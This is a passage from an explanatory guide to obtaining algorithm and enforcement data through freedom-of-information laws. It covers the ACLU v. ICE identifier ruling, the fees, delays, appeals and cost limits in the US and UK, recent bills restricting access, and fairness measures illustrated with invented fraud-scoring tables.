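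The ACLU sued in July 2019, and ICE sent 21 Excel spreadsheets that September. Some tabs had up to a million rows for a single year. The data for four of the five stages included an A-Number column, but ICE had filled every cell in it with the same reference to the two privacy exemptions.

The following invented tables show what that did to the data. The first lists three people's risk ratings:

| A-Number column as released | With a unique identifier | Flight risk |
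|---|---|---|
| (b)(6), (b)(7)(C) | K7Q | Low |
| (b)(6), (b)(7)(C) | M2X | High |
| (b)(6), (b)(7)(C) | R9D | Low |

The second lists stays in detention:

| A-Number column as released | With a unique identifier | Facility | Days held |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(6), (b)(7)(C) | M2X | Eastfield | 12 |
| (b)(6), (b)(7)(C) | K7Q | Eastfield | 5 |
| (b)(6), (b)(7)(C) | K7Q | Northgate | 30 |

The identifiers show that ICE held two people, one for 12 days and the other, who had a low risk rating, for 35. They also show that R9D has no detention record. With only the redacted column, the tables contain three ratings and three stays with nothing connecting them, and a reader might assume that ICE held each person once, for an average of about 16 days. An auditor comparing ratings with detention needs the identifiers to link the two, because statistical methods cannot reliably recover that link from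 the redacted version.

In a partial settlement, the ACLU stopped contesting the removal of the A-Numbers, which left only the question of whether ICE had to replace them. Judge George Daniels ruled for ICE on 10 March 2021. He held that inserting identifiers would create new records, and that the relationships between events were a "conceptual abstraction" that ICE's databases did not contain.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed that decision on 26 January 2023. Its opinion in *ACLU Immigrants' Rts. Project v. ICE* (2023) distinguishes an A-Number's content from its function. ICE can withhold the content because it identifies a person. But the number also connects records that ICE has no right to withhold, and any meaningless code could connect them equally well. Judge Reena Raggi compared the A-Number to the secret combination of a vault of public records.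 An agency could keep the combination secret, but it would have to open the vault or change the combination.

The court worried that a ruling for ICE would reward agencies for making exempt information the only way to reach non-exempt records. It also saw no need for the kind of judgment that had troubled other courts, because a program could replace the numbers automatically. ICE had conceded that the work would not be too burdensome, and the ACLU had supplied a few lines of code to do it, according to EFF.

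Unlike the recoded categories in *Sander*, an identifier such as K7Q conveys nothing about the person. Changing "Filipino" to "other" requires deciding which categories to merge, and the new label carries less information than the old one. The Second Circuit also cited a 2017 decision in which the California Supreme Court told a trial court to consider replacing exempt data with fictional numbers. A California requester who only needs linked rows therefore has an argument that *Sander* doesn't apply.

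### How far the ruling reaches

Federal courts have disagreed about whether agencies must replace private identifiers needed to link a database, so *U.S. Immigration Enforcement Data*, a guide by a lawyer who worked on the ACLU's case, is too broad when it calls this requirement "black-letter law". The Second Circuit's decision in that case binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the judges limited it to its "particular circumstances". ICE itself used the A-Number to look people up and had no other way of connecting their records. In 2021, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. had taken the opposite view of a request for anonymous identifiers.

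The judges also didn't decide whether ICE must produce a single spreadsheet with a row for each person. Two trial courts had already held that producing one would create a new record. A requester is safer asking for the separate tables with a shared identifier and joining them afterwards.

The ACLU's case produced linked ICE data, which the guide describes as covering fiscal years 2012 to 2023, with tables of arrests, risk assessments, detentions and deportations. Before that, the Vera Institute, which studies detention, had to write an algorithm to reconstruct people's detention histories from one ICE dataset, because ICE had redacted the identifiers that would have linked a transferred person's separate stays.

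Newer releases also have identifiers but cover different subjects. *Declaration of Stan Veuger, et al* (Veuger, Asad and colleagues, 2026), a statement for another lawsuit against ICE, lists the five tables in the latest release: encounters, arrests, detainers (requests that a jail hold someone or give notice of their release), detentions and removals. None is a table of risk assessments, so anyone auditing ICE's risk tool would have to use the older data or make a separate request.

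The identifiers change with every release, so researchers can't follow a person from one to the next. This hinders long-term studies but helps protect privacy. If the identifiers stayed the same, someone could join a release that included birth years to another that included towns, and get more detail than ICE had meant to publish in one place. The identifiers also don't match those in immigration court data, according to Big Local News' *The Deportation Data Project*, so the public can't directly link an arrest to the court case that followed.

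An identifier also makes each row more revealing. Someone who knows when and where ICE arrested a neighbour might find that arrest, then use the identifier to find the rest of the person's history. The risk also depends on how the agency creates the identifier. Big Local News' *Appendix C — Arrests* describes ICE's identifiers as hashes, which are scrambled codes that software calculates from another value. An A-Number has at most nine digits, so if an agency hashed A-Numbers without adding a secret value, anyone could hash every possible number and look for matches. An agency can prevent this by giving each person a random code instead.

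### Scanned pages, spreadsheets and code lists

ICE at least sent the ACLU spreadsheets. If an agency instead prints a table and scans it, the result is an image that a computer can't sort or add up. The requester has to retype the figures or use optical character recognition, and both methods introduce mistakes. If the software reads a score of 0.31 as 0.81, a low-risk claimant appears high-risk in the data. Printing may also cut off columns of a wide table or spread them over several pages.

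Since 1996, US federal agencies have had to provide records in the form or format the requester asks for, if they can readily do so. If ClaimCheck belonged to a federal agency that could already export its scores as a spreadsheet, the agency would have little excuse for sending scans. But in *Aguiar v. DEA* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that the Drug Enforcement Administration didn't have to turn location coordinates into maps, because it lacked the necessary software and staff would have had to make editorial choices.

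Courts disagree about what "format" covers. In *Sai v. TSA* (2020), a federal trial court limited the term to file types, such as PDF or JPEG. The Second Circuit read it more broadly, to include how data are arranged, and relied partly on that reading when it ordered ICE to use identifiers. That court did not say how much rearranging a requester could demand.

Officials have some reason to be cautious about releasing original files. These can contain information that isn't visible on screen, as Rotterdam found when it released its training data by mistake. An agency can reduce the risk by exporting only the approved columns to a new CSV file, a plain-text table with no hidden sheets or formulas. A CSV file also avoids Excel's limit of just over one million rows per sheet, which a large agency's data can exceed.

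Even a clean spreadsheet may be unreadable without a list of what its codes mean. ATF usually uses the code S5 for a gun that it traces to a police force or government agency, but S6, SH and DN also indicate that origin. A reporter who received the trace data and knew only about S5 would count too few guns, and nothing in the total would suggest a mistake.

The same problem affects ICE's arrest data. Kocher's *A First Look at the Latest ICE Arrest Data* reports that a new column called "Case Threat Level" contains the values 1, 2 and 3, with no clear meaning, and is blank for 48% to 73% of arrests, depending on the year. If a reader assumes that 3 is the most dangerous level but ICE uses 1 for that, the reader's conclusions about threat levels would be backwards.

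### Fields that disappear between releases

An agency may withhold fields that it has released before. In August 2016, TRAC, the Syracuse University centre that later won access to much of ICE's data dictionary, filed a request, and ICE withheld many fields it had previously given the centre. ICE argued that the earlier disclosures had been voluntary and that producing the fields again would mean creating new records.

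According to the Department of Justice's *Long v. ICE* (2018), an official summary of the ruling, Judge Amit Mehta accepted that an agency can change its mind about voluntary disclosures. But he could not tell whether the missing fields really required new records, because most of ICE's reasons did not relate to particular requests or pieces of data. He ruled for neither side at that stage. An earlier release is therefore useful evidence that an agency can produce a column, but it does not by itself oblige the agency to do so again.

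ICE made more changes to the data it released in March 2026 to the Deportation Data Project, which collects and publishes immigration enforcement records. The project's *ICE data release* (2026) lists the problems. ICE had left out detention in hospitals and medical centres, which affected few stays but made hospital detention impossible to study. It had also renamed several columns and blacked out the case category for some people, most of whom appeared to have had a "credible fear" interview, an early step in seeking asylum.

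ICE may have had a privacy reason for protecting people who fear persecution, but a redaction that falls mainly on one group distorts a comparison more than one spread randomly across the file. If asylum seekers' rows have no category, an analyst who drops incomplete rows drops them too, and the remaining figures describe a different population.

Kocher's comparison of the arrest tables shows why a list of columns isn't enough to judge what a release contains. The March file still had a County column, but it was empty for all four fiscal years. ICE had dropped a column that grouped its enforcement programs, though analysts could rebuild the groups from a more detailed column. ICE had also added useful fields, including an almost complete one that identified the local office responsible for an arrest.

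Before using the file, Kocher checked that the old and new releases gave similar totals for overlapping months. He recommended replacing the old arrest data rather than adding the new months to it. The statement by Veuger and colleagues gives another reason to replace the data. ICE appears to revise old records, for example after deporting someone, so two releases can show the same month differently.

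A requester can guard against some of these changes by attaching the column list from the last release and asking the agency to explain any missing columns. Keeping the original files and code lists also helps, since the agency may later be unable to explain codes it no longer uses.

### What each safeguard costs a community group

Deleting names and addresses limits a community group's analysis the least, because every row stays in the file and members can still compare scores and outcomes for any group in the data. But the remaining details may identify someone, as the five ClaimCheck rows show. A tenants' association that publishes such a file could expose its own members, so it has to check first whether anyone is recognisable. Many small groups don't have the skills to do this.

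Grouping values into broader categories lowers the risk but prevents some comparisons. If the city dropped birth years from the ClaimCheck table and merged the two districts, a neighbour would find three women and two men. The association could still compare women with men, but could no longer check whether the system treats older people or Harbour residents differently. The plans in *Sander* merged graduation years into bands of up to nine years, which would blur the effect of any change in the exam within a band. Merging categories may also leave an organisation of Filipino lawyers with no figures about Filipinos.

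Agencies that publish totals often hide small counts instead. Suppose the city plans to release these invented figures, but hides any count below 10:

| District | Claimants scored | Claimants flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |
| Harbour | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| Mill | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Whole city | 1,840 | 134 | 7.3% |

The city has to hide a second district's count, probably Harbour's, as well as the 8 and its percentage, because otherwise anyone could recover the 8 by subtracting 90 and 36 from 134. Residents of Mill can then calculate only that the system flagged 44 of the 340 claimants in the two districts together, or about 13%, and can no longer see the highest rate in the city. They could ask for three years of figures combined, which would probably bring Mill's count above 10, but then they couldn't see whether the rate had changed from year to year.

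Supervised access can preserve more detail because users work with individual records in a controlled place and take away only approved results. One proposal in *Sander* would have put the data in a "safe room" with an on-site operator and limited hours. Users would have had to explain their purpose and promise not to identify anyone. The plan still left out about 30% of student records, including those of American Indian, Filipino and Pacific Islander applicants.

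To use a safe room, members of a community group have to travel, take time off work and find someone who can use statistical software. They can't look through the data together, and the agency may get to decide whose purpose is good enough. A university partner could do the analysis, but the group would have to trust the partner's choices. The California courts held that the state's public-records law gave them no power to order a safe room, so the group would have to persuade the agency to offer one.

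Often the easiest way to protect people's privacy is to request fewer columns. To check whether ClaimCheck flags women more often than men, and how often investigators find nothing wrong, a group needs only the gender, flag and outcome for each score. Leaving out birth year, district and health makes people much harder to recognise and doesn't require the city to create new values. However, the group may miss problems it hadn't thought to look for, such as higher scores for people with depression. It can ask about health in a second request, without gender or district, provided the city uses new identifiers so that nobody can join the two files.

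## What a request costs in time and money

A community group that asks for gender data first and health data later has to wait for the agency twice. US federal agencies have 20 working days to answer a request, or 30 in unusual circumstances. In fiscal year 2025, they took an average of 49 days to finish requests they classed as simple, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). A request for several linked database tables would probably count as complex, because that class covers requests that involve a lot of material or several searches. About a quarter of the complex requests that agencies finished took more than 100 days.

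Those times leave out requests that were still waiting. At the end of the year, 339,671 requests had passed the legal deadline, 27% more than a year earlier. Agencies had received a record 1,707,197 requests and processed 1,635,055, a gap of about 72,000 that nearly matches the growth in the backlog. Over the same period, the number of full-time-equivalent FOIA staff fell from 5,628 to 4,823.

The totals are a poor guide to any one agency because the Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests and held half the backlog, while 72 of the 117 agencies had fewer than 100 overdue requests each. A requester can look up an agency's record on FOIA.gov before deciding how long to allow for a response. Across the government, agencies fully granted 9.5% of the requests they processed.

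UK central government answers requests on time more often. The Cabinet Office's bulletin *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) reports that 39 central bodies answered 89% of requests on time between January and March 2026, up from 76% a year earlier. "On time" includes any extension the law permits. The improvement came from bodies outside the main ministries, mainly the National Archives, which had been struggling with requests for old military service records. The figure for the ministries fell from 91% to 88%.

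The same bodies fully granted 37% of the requests they could resolve and 26% of all the requests they received. The 37% leaves out, for example, requests for information they did not hold. Even the 26% is well above the American figure, though the two countries count requests differently and receive different kinds.

### What agencies charge

Under the US federal FOIA, fees depend on who is asking and why. Agencies can charge for searching for records, copying them, and reviewing them to decide what to withhold.

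| Requester | What the agency can charge for |
|---|---|
| Someone with a commercial purpose | Search, review and copying |
| News media, and educational or noncommercial scientific institutions | Copying, after the first 100 pages |
| Anyone else, including most community groups | Search after the first two hours, and copying after the first 100 pages |

An agency must waive or reduce the fee if disclosure is likely to contribute significantly to public understanding of the government's work and is not primarily in the requester's commercial interest. So a tenants' association asking about a scoring system should explain how it plans to publish the results and what the data would show about the agency. An agency that misses its deadline generally loses the right to charge search fees, though the law makes exceptions for large requests.

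Agencies can sometimes charge for the programming a data request requires. The Justice Department's rules allow it to bill for the direct cost of writing a new program to find records. California agencies can normally charge only for copying, typically 10 to 50 cents a page, but state law also lets them charge for programming or data extraction needed to produce an electronic record. The city of Hayward interpreted this broadly and billed the National Lawyers Guild more than $3,000, largely for staff time spent editing exempt material out of police body-camera footage. In 2020 the California Supreme Court ruled that "extraction" did not cover that work. A California agency can still charge for writing a query that pulls scores from a database, but not for the hours spent redacting the results.

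Fees play a small part in the federal FOIA system. According to the Department of Justice, all FOIA work in fiscal 2025 cost $661 million, and agencies collected $2.5 million in fees, or about $1.50 per request processed. Agencies closed fewer than one request in 200 for fee-related reasons. These averages include huge numbers of simple requests, so someone who wants a database could still face a large bill.

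The fees quoted for algorithm records are poorly documented, partly because requesters who give up after seeing an estimate rarely publish it. Refusals because of cost are easier to trace, especially in the UK, where officials can refuse an expensive request outright.

### How the UK cost limit works

A UK authority may refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would cost more than a fixed limit. The limit is £600 for central government and £450 for other public bodies, with staff time valued at £25 an hour whatever the official earns (mySociety, 2026). That allows 24 hours of work for a ministry and 18 for a council. Scotland's separate law uses £600 and £15 an hour, which allows 40 hours. The authority can't count time spent weighing the public interest or blacking out passages.

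Suppose an English city council ran ClaimCheck, the invented fraud-scoring system, and flagged 1,200 claims in 2025. A requester wants to know why investigators closed each case as they did. The database holds only a code for the outcome, so an official would have to search every case file for the investigator's reasons.

| Request | Work that counts | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investigator's reasons in all 1,200 flagged cases | Three minutes for each file | 60 | £1,500 |
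| Score, gender and outcome code for every claim scored in 2025 | Writing and checking one query, and finding the list of codes | 6 | £150 |
| The same data, plus the reasons in every tenth flagged case | Six hours for the data, and three minutes for each of 120 files | 12 | £300 |

The council can refuse the 60-hour request, and a ministry or a Scottish council could too. The six-hour request covers far more people, because a query takes about as long to write for 50,000 rows as for 500. Adding every tenth file would show some of the investigators' reasoning and still leave six hours to spare. If investigators blamed the claimant's paperwork in 30% of the sampled files, the true share across all files would probably be within about eight percentage points of 30%.

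Splitting the large request into four of 300 files each would not work. Each would take 15 hours, but an authority can add together similar requests made within 60 working days by one person or by people acting together. mySociety warns that some authorities interpret "similar" broadly. If the members of a group all write to the council in the same month, the council could count their requests as one.

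A requester can question the council's estimate by asking how many files it counted, how many minutes it allowed for each, and whether the system can export the same information. Authorities are supposed to help people bring a request under the limit, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has criticised some for failing to do so. But if the estimate is sound, the council can refuse the request however important the information is. Press Gazette quotes the objection that cost refusals are "not subject to any public-interest balancing test".

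In the first quarter of 2026, the monitored central bodies refused 2,196 requests on cost grounds, or 15% of those they could resolve. The cost limits have not changed for more than 20 years, and neither has the £25 hourly rate, so a ministry must still spend up to 24 hours on a request, as it did in 2005. This weakens the critics' point that £600 then would be about £1,097 now. Better software should let officials find more in that time, although it helps little when a department keeps the reasons for its decisions in scanned letters.

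### Does it matter who asks?

In *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, Worthy, John and Vannoni (2017) randomly assigned English parish councils, the smallest units of local government, to receive either a formal freedom-of-information request or an informal request for the same information. Councils were more than twice as likely to comply with the formal request. The information was routine, so the experiment doesn't show that legal wording would make a council more likely to release information about a fraud model. But it suggests that a friendly email to the press office, which Lighthouse Reports recommends as a first step, shouldn't replace a formal request.

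A legal request can also help people who have little influence. Peisakhin and Pinto (2010) worked with slum residents in Delhi applying for ration cards, which entitle poor households to subsidised food. They randomly assigned applicants to apply in the ordinary way, add a letter of support from a local organisation, pay a bribe, or follow up with a request under India's Right to Information Act asking what had happened to their application. The information request worked almost as well as the bribe. However, each applicant was asking about a single file, and an official can deal with such a request by processing the card.

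Officials can look up the person behind a request. Michener and colleagues (2020), in *Googling the Requester*, tested whether this affects responses in Brazil by sending some requests under names that a web search would link to a well-known research institution and others under names with no such link. They found that officials favoured the names linked to the institution. A neighbourhood group might therefore benefit from asking a university to send or co-sign its request, though it would then depend on a partner.

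The law itself treats some requesters differently, as the federal fee table shows. In Illinois, an agency can label someone a "recurrent requester" for sending it seven requests in seven days, 15 in 30 days or 50 in a year. The agency then has 21 business days to respond instead of five, according to the Better Government Association. News media, nonprofits and academic organisations are exempt, but a resident who copied Lighthouse's tactic of filing extra requests when talks stalled could lose the five-day deadline.

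Businesses and people seeking their own files often use these laws more than the reporters and watchdogs that legislators had in mind. In *FOIA, Inc.*, Kwoka (2016) examined requests to several US federal agencies and found that businesses sent most of them at some agencies, in certain cases to resell the information. At the Department of Homeland Security, many requests come from immigrants who need their own files, or from their lawyers. Someone asking for a database joins the same queue, which helps explain why an office that handles thousands of files a month may have nobody who knows how to export a table.

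### Appealing a refusal

A requester who thinks a federal agency has wrongly withheld data first appeals to the head of the agency, and has at least 90 days to do so. The appeal should address each column or document separately, because an official may agree to release some of them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide. In fiscal 2025, agencies took an average of 94 days, but the Social Security Administration averaged 10 and the Department of War 195. Agencies received about 32,000 appeals that year, 59% more than the year before, and the backlog more than doubled to 11,652.

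Mediation is free and can run alongside an appeal. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman, tries to settle disputes between requesters and agencies but can't order a release. It handled 6,061 cases in fiscal 2025 and closed 99% of its cases within 90 days (OGIS, 2026). Mediation is most useful when the two sides have misunderstood each other, for example about which table a requester wants. An agency determined to protect a vendor's secrets can reject OGIS's advice.

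The next step is a lawsuit in federal court, where the judge considers the question afresh and the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. That burden matters a great deal in disputes about data, because the requester has to argue about the contents of columns they can't see. Agencies usually try to meet it with written statements from officials. The court may order the government to pay the requester's legal fees if the requester has "substantially prevailed", either by winning an order or because the agency released records after the case began. Illinois law requires the court to award reasonable fees to a requester who wins. Someone who sues without a lawyer can't claim fees for their own time.

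In the UK, a requester can ask the authority for an internal review, then complain to the ICO, which can order disclosure, and then appeal to a tribunal. All three steps are free. Each side normally pays its own costs at the tribunal, so an authority with in-house lawyers has an advantage over a resident who would have to hire one. Complaining to Spain's transparency council is also free, but a Spanish court can order the loser to pay the other side's costs, as happened to Civio when it lost its appeal over BOSCO.

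Requesters have good reason not to take a first refusal as final. The DWP, for example, released redacted impact assessments after complaints to the ICO. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026) reports that requesters in Scotland appealed to the commissioner over only 1% of requests in 2025–26, and that 77% of the commissioner's decisions were wholly or partly in the requester's favour. People tend to appeal when they have a good case, so the chance of overturning a typical refusal would be lower than 77%.

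The court cases over algorithm records and government databases took much longer than any of these averages:

| Case | Request | Ruling | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ACLU v. ICE* | October 2018 | January 2023 | 4 years 3 months |
| *Chapman v. Chicago* | August 2018 | May 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| BOSCO (Civio) | September 2018 | September 2025 | 7 years |
| *Long v. ICE* | October 2010 (first of seven) | December 2025 | 15 years 2 months |

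These disputes were unusually hard-fought, and most requesters who appeal will never reach a supreme court. But they show how much time and expense an agency can impose on a requester by continuing to litigate. Data released after five years can still help document how a system treated people, but by then the agency may have replaced the model and closed the cases of everyone wrongly flagged.

### Fewer staff and more requests

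Agencies have a reasonable complaint about workload. In fiscal 2025, US federal agencies received about 354 requests for each full-time member of FOIA staff, up from 267 the year before. Staff processed about 339 requests each, up from 266, but the backlog still grew because requests rose while staffing fell.

OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records a 16% fall in full-time FOIA staff across the 15 Cabinet departments and 10 independent agencies, while their backlogs rose 27%. Many of those who left were experienced. According to the news outlet NOTUS, The Washington Post found at least 26 lawsuits in which agencies linked staff cuts to a weaker ability to respond in their court filings. NOTUS also reports that one person handles every FOIA request for the Bureau of Land Management in Arizona.

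The Department of Education lost more than half its full-time FOIA staff. Blutstein (2026) reports in *FOIA News* that the department's backlog rose 83% in the year, to 4,570 requests. The department counted 3,916 requests as processed, but requesters had withdrawn 1,508 of those, so it dealt with about 2,400. An agency's output can therefore look better when people give up waiting and withdraw their requests.

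Agencies can also close requests unless the people who filed them confirm they are still interested. Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025) reported that the Energy Department announced such a rule in August 2025. Anyone who had filed a request before October 2024 had to confirm their interest by email or lose the request. Clearing out abandoned requests helps everyone still in the queue, but a volunteer group could lose a request it still needs if its email address has changed or its one active member has moved away.

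*Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that requests have also increased in the UK, where government departments received 46,545 in 2025, up 21%. Growth had slowed to 2% year on year by early 2026, according to the Cabinet Office. But complaints are still rising. The ICO received over 10,000 about freedom of information in 2025–26, up more than 40%, Local Government Lawyer reported.

A high volume of requests doesn't always lead to late replies. New Zealand's agencies completed 44,431 official information requests in the first half of 2026, the most since reporting began in 2016, and answered 98.4% on time, according to the Public Service Commission (2026). New Zealand is a small country with its own law and habits, so it can't serve as a template for Washington.

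mySociety's *The growing case to protect FOI* (2026) argues that the better remedy is for agencies to publish more without waiting for a request. For an algorithmic system, an agency could publish a yearly file of scores, referrals and outcomes by group, with its code list. It would then have to solve the privacy problems only once, instead of arguing about them with every requester.

### AI on both sides of a request

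Chatbots have made it much easier to write a request or an appeal. Rosenbaum suspects they explain part of the British increase, though agencies can't reliably tell who used one. For someone without a lawyer, a tool that drafts a request in the right legal terms removes one of the barriers that limited the use of these laws to professionals.

The same tools can waste officials' time. MuckRock's *Three predictions about AI’s impact on FOIA and how you can help* describes requesters who paste a refusal into a chatbot and send whatever appeal it writes, sometimes citing court cases that don't exist. An official has to check each one. A requester who uses AI should look up every case and section number, and remove any argument that doesn't fit the refusal.

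Scotland has the clearest figures on heavy use. Appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner rose from 593 to 1,084 in a year. In one two-month period, two applicants sent 120 appeals that appeared to be written entirely by AI, but these account for only about a quarter of the increase. The commissioner plans to cap live appeals at five per person, though the cap had yet to take effect according to Scottish Legal News' *Scottish Information Commissioner plans appeal cap after cases surge*. The cap would prevent one person from filing appeals in bulk, with or without AI. It would also prevent a researcher who had asked 32 councils the same question about their software, and been refused by ten, from appealing all ten refusals at once.

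Agencies are also turning to AI. The Departments of Homeland Security, State and Justice and the National Archives have tried it for FOIA work, according to *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, a September 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the media lawyer Adam Marshall. Marshall proposes judging each use by how likely it is to go wrong and how much harm an error would do. Acknowledging a request, reporting its place in the queue and removing duplicate documents carry little risk, while decisions at the core of the law carry far more.

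If an AI search tool misses an algorithm's validation study because the study's title doesn't include the software's name, the agency may tell the requester that it has no such record. The requester can't distinguish that reply from one sent by an agency that never tested its system. Federal agencies already close about 30% of requests by saying they found no records. Naming the document type, office and vendor in the request gives any search, human or automated, more to match.

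A subcommittee of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee, on which Marshall served, asked the Justice Department in 2024 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The department had not done so when he wrote. The White House's 2025 rules require extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, but FOIA processing isn't among the uses presumed to be high-impact. Marshall wants agencies to test whether a tool gets more records to the public sooner. That is a sensible condition, because faster refusals would also shorten the average wait.

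### Recent attempts to restrict access

California's legislature considered several ways of making requests harder in 2026 and enacted the mildest. As first proposed in March, Assembly Bill 1821, by Blanca Pacheco, would have imposed a charge for any request that took more than two hours of searching, or for anyone whose requests took more than ten hours in a month. Journalists and educational institutions would have been exempt, but a tenants' association asking for the six-hour ClaimCheck export would have had to pay.

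Pacheco dropped the fees to get the bill through the Assembly, then brought a version of them back in June. Agencies could have charged $22 to $66 an hour for search and review if they judged a request commercial, according to CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news site. Agencies could also have asked a court to declare that a requester had acted with "malicious intent". The bill would have let an agency treat people as commercial requesters if they failed to explain themselves "promptly", but didn't define that word. At $66 an hour, the ClaimCheck export would have cost almost $400. Current law lets agencies charge only the direct cost of producing it.

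Cities and counties, which co-wrote the bill, argued that taxpayers were subsidising other people's businesses. One requester had wanted Bay Area officials' emails to train an AI product for sale to local governments. Another had asked Fresno County for five years of emergency-call records as a prank. Lassen News' *California lawmaker rolls back new public records barriers after fierce opposition* (2026) reported a survey by the counties' association, which found that requests had risen nearly 50% over three years and the staff time spent on them had risen 56%. Opponents replied that agencies could already refuse unduly burdensome requests. That addresses the prank request better than the company's, which might be manageable and still serve only the company's profit.

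After newspapers and civil-liberties groups objected, Pacheco removed the fees and the malicious-intent clause. The version that became law on 30 September 2026 gives agencies 10 business days, instead of 10 calendar days, to decide whether they hold records they can release, and lets them extend that by up to 14 business days. CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026) lists the need "to compile data" or write a program to extract it among the grounds for an extension. Requests for algorithm data will often qualify, so requesters should expect to wait almost five weeks for a decision and longer for the data.

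A second California bill, SB 1159, became law the same day, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The law excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may request records or take part in public meetings. The bill's original findings, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), warned of "thousands or millions of automated public records requests". Nearly all the incidents its supporters cited involved something other than records requests, chiefly some 20,000 AI-written comments on a proposed air-quality rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) proposed wording to protect people who use AI to take part, which would matter to disabled requesters and to anyone writing in a second language.

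Most such bills failed in Illinois in 2025. The Better Government Association found 80 that affected the state's FOIA, most of which would have weakened it, and only four became law. None of the 19 that would simply have made requesting more cumbersome got past introduction. One of the four that passed, HB 3339, affects research on algorithms because it exempts all the information that the Illinois State Police collect with automated licence-plate readers, along with anything produced by analysing it. Someone checking which neighbourhoods the readers scan most can no longer rely on a request to get this data, and faster replies or lower fees would not change that.

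Ontario's government changed its law retroactively to exempt ministers' records. One department then issued 48 refusals in just under two months, according to *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026), a British data journalist's weekly round-up. Officials also stopped work on requests for more than a week while they waited for guidance on the new rules.

In Britain, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that ministers were considering a lower cost limit. In April the government told Parliament only that any change would be "subject to Parliamentary scrutiny". mySociety explains that ministers could make the change through regulations that become law without a vote unless MPs force one. A limit of 10 hours for councils would rule out the 12-hour ClaimCheck request, including its sample, but not the six-hour one. By late October the limits had not changed, and Miller reported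 that a health workers' union and a group of MPs were asking the government to lift them so that they could find out about asbestos in hospitals.

The ICO has discussed restrictions of its own. A note of a discussion in March, released under the FOI Act, records proposals to require proof of identity, limit how many requests one person could send to an authority, and end the right to have a tribunal reconsider the merits of a case. *Is the ICO exploring ways to gut the FOI Act?* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, quotes the regulator's reply that this was an internal sharing of ideas. Most of the proposals would need an act of Parliament. An identity check would most affect benefit claimants and migrants, who may not want an agency to know they are asking how it scores them.

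## What an auditor can and cannot calculate from released data

Once an agency releases data, an auditor can test whether the agency's system treated one group worse than another. An auditor can measure this in several ways, which can give different answers about which group is worse off. The measures also require different data, so a requester has to choose one before deciding which columns to ask for.

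Suppose the city that runs ClaimCheck, the invented fraud-scoring system, scores 1,000 claimants born abroad and 1,000 born in the country. Investigators then check all 2,000, whether or not ClaimCheck flagged them, and find out whom the city had overpaid. The results fill two confusion matrices, which count the system's correct and incorrect predictions of each kind:

| Group | What investigators found | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
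|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | Overpaid | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Born abroad | Paid correctly | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Born in the country | Overpaid | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Born in the country | Paid correctly | 45 | 855 | 900 |

An auditor can calculate three common measures from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Everyone flagged ÷ everyone scored | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 105 ÷ 1,000 = 10.5% |
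| False positive rate | Flagged by mistake ÷ everyone paid correctly | 70 ÷ 700 = 10% | 45 ÷ 900 = 5% |
| Share of flags that were correct | Flagged and overpaid ÷ everyone flagged | 180 ÷ 250 = 72% | 60 ÷ 105 = 57% |

Claimants born abroad are worse off by the first two measures. ClaimCheck flags them more than twice as often, and a correctly paid claimant is twice as likely to be mistakenly flagged if born abroad. Claimants born in the country are worse off by the third measure, because 43% of the flags on them are mistaken, compared with 28% for claimants born abroad.

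The measures give different results because the city had overpaid 30% of claimants born abroad and 10% of those born in the country. ClaimCheck catches 60% of the overpaid claimants in both groups. To make 72% of the flags correct in both groups without catching fewer overpayments, the city would have to cut the mistaken flags on people born in the country from 45 to about 23. Their false positive rate would then fall to 2.6%, and the rate for people born abroad would be almost four times as high instead of twice as high. The long dispute over COMPAS, a score used in the United States to predict reoffending, involved the same conflict between measures.

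The choice of measure depends on the harm. If an investigation is a burden whatever the result, as it was for Pepita Ceelie in Rotterdam, the selection rate matters most. The false positive rate measures how often the system puts people who did nothing wrong under suspicion. The share of flags that are correct matters if caseworkers treat every flag as equally strong evidence.

### Three levels of access

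Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, distinguish three levels of access to audit data. Applied to ClaimCheck, they would allow the following:

| What the city releases | Questions an auditor can answer | Questions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals only | Did ClaimCheck flag one group more often? If the totals include outcomes, how often was it wrong about each? | Does the gap remain among people of the same age, or with similar claims? |
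| One row per person, with scores | The same questions for any group in the columns. Would a higher cut-off for flags narrow the gap? | Why did a person get a particular score? |
| One row per person, without scores | Who claimed, and whom had the city overpaid? | How did ClaimCheck itself treat each group? |

From totals, an auditor can calculate measures only for the groups the agency chose to count. The eight counts for ClaimCheck are enough to calculate all three measures for people born abroad and people born in the country, but not for older women born abroad. With individual rows, the auditor can select that group without asking the city for more data. A column showing whom the system flagged is enough for the three measures, but the auditor needs the scores to test other cut-offs.

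Without scores or flags, the auditor has to build a copy of the system. The auditor trains the same type of model, with the same settings, on some of the rows and uses it to score the rest. The resulting measures describe the copy, which may differ from the original if the agency trained its model on other data.

### Group figures in the Dutch childcare-benefit case

In the Netherlands, simple selection rates for two groups helped parents win discrimination cases. The tax authority's benefits office had checked childcare benefit recipients strictly and imposed heavy consequences for small mistakes. Dozens of parents complained that it had targeted them because of their foreign origin. They had little way to prove it, because even those who saw their own files could not tell what had prompted a check, according to *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*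 by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens).

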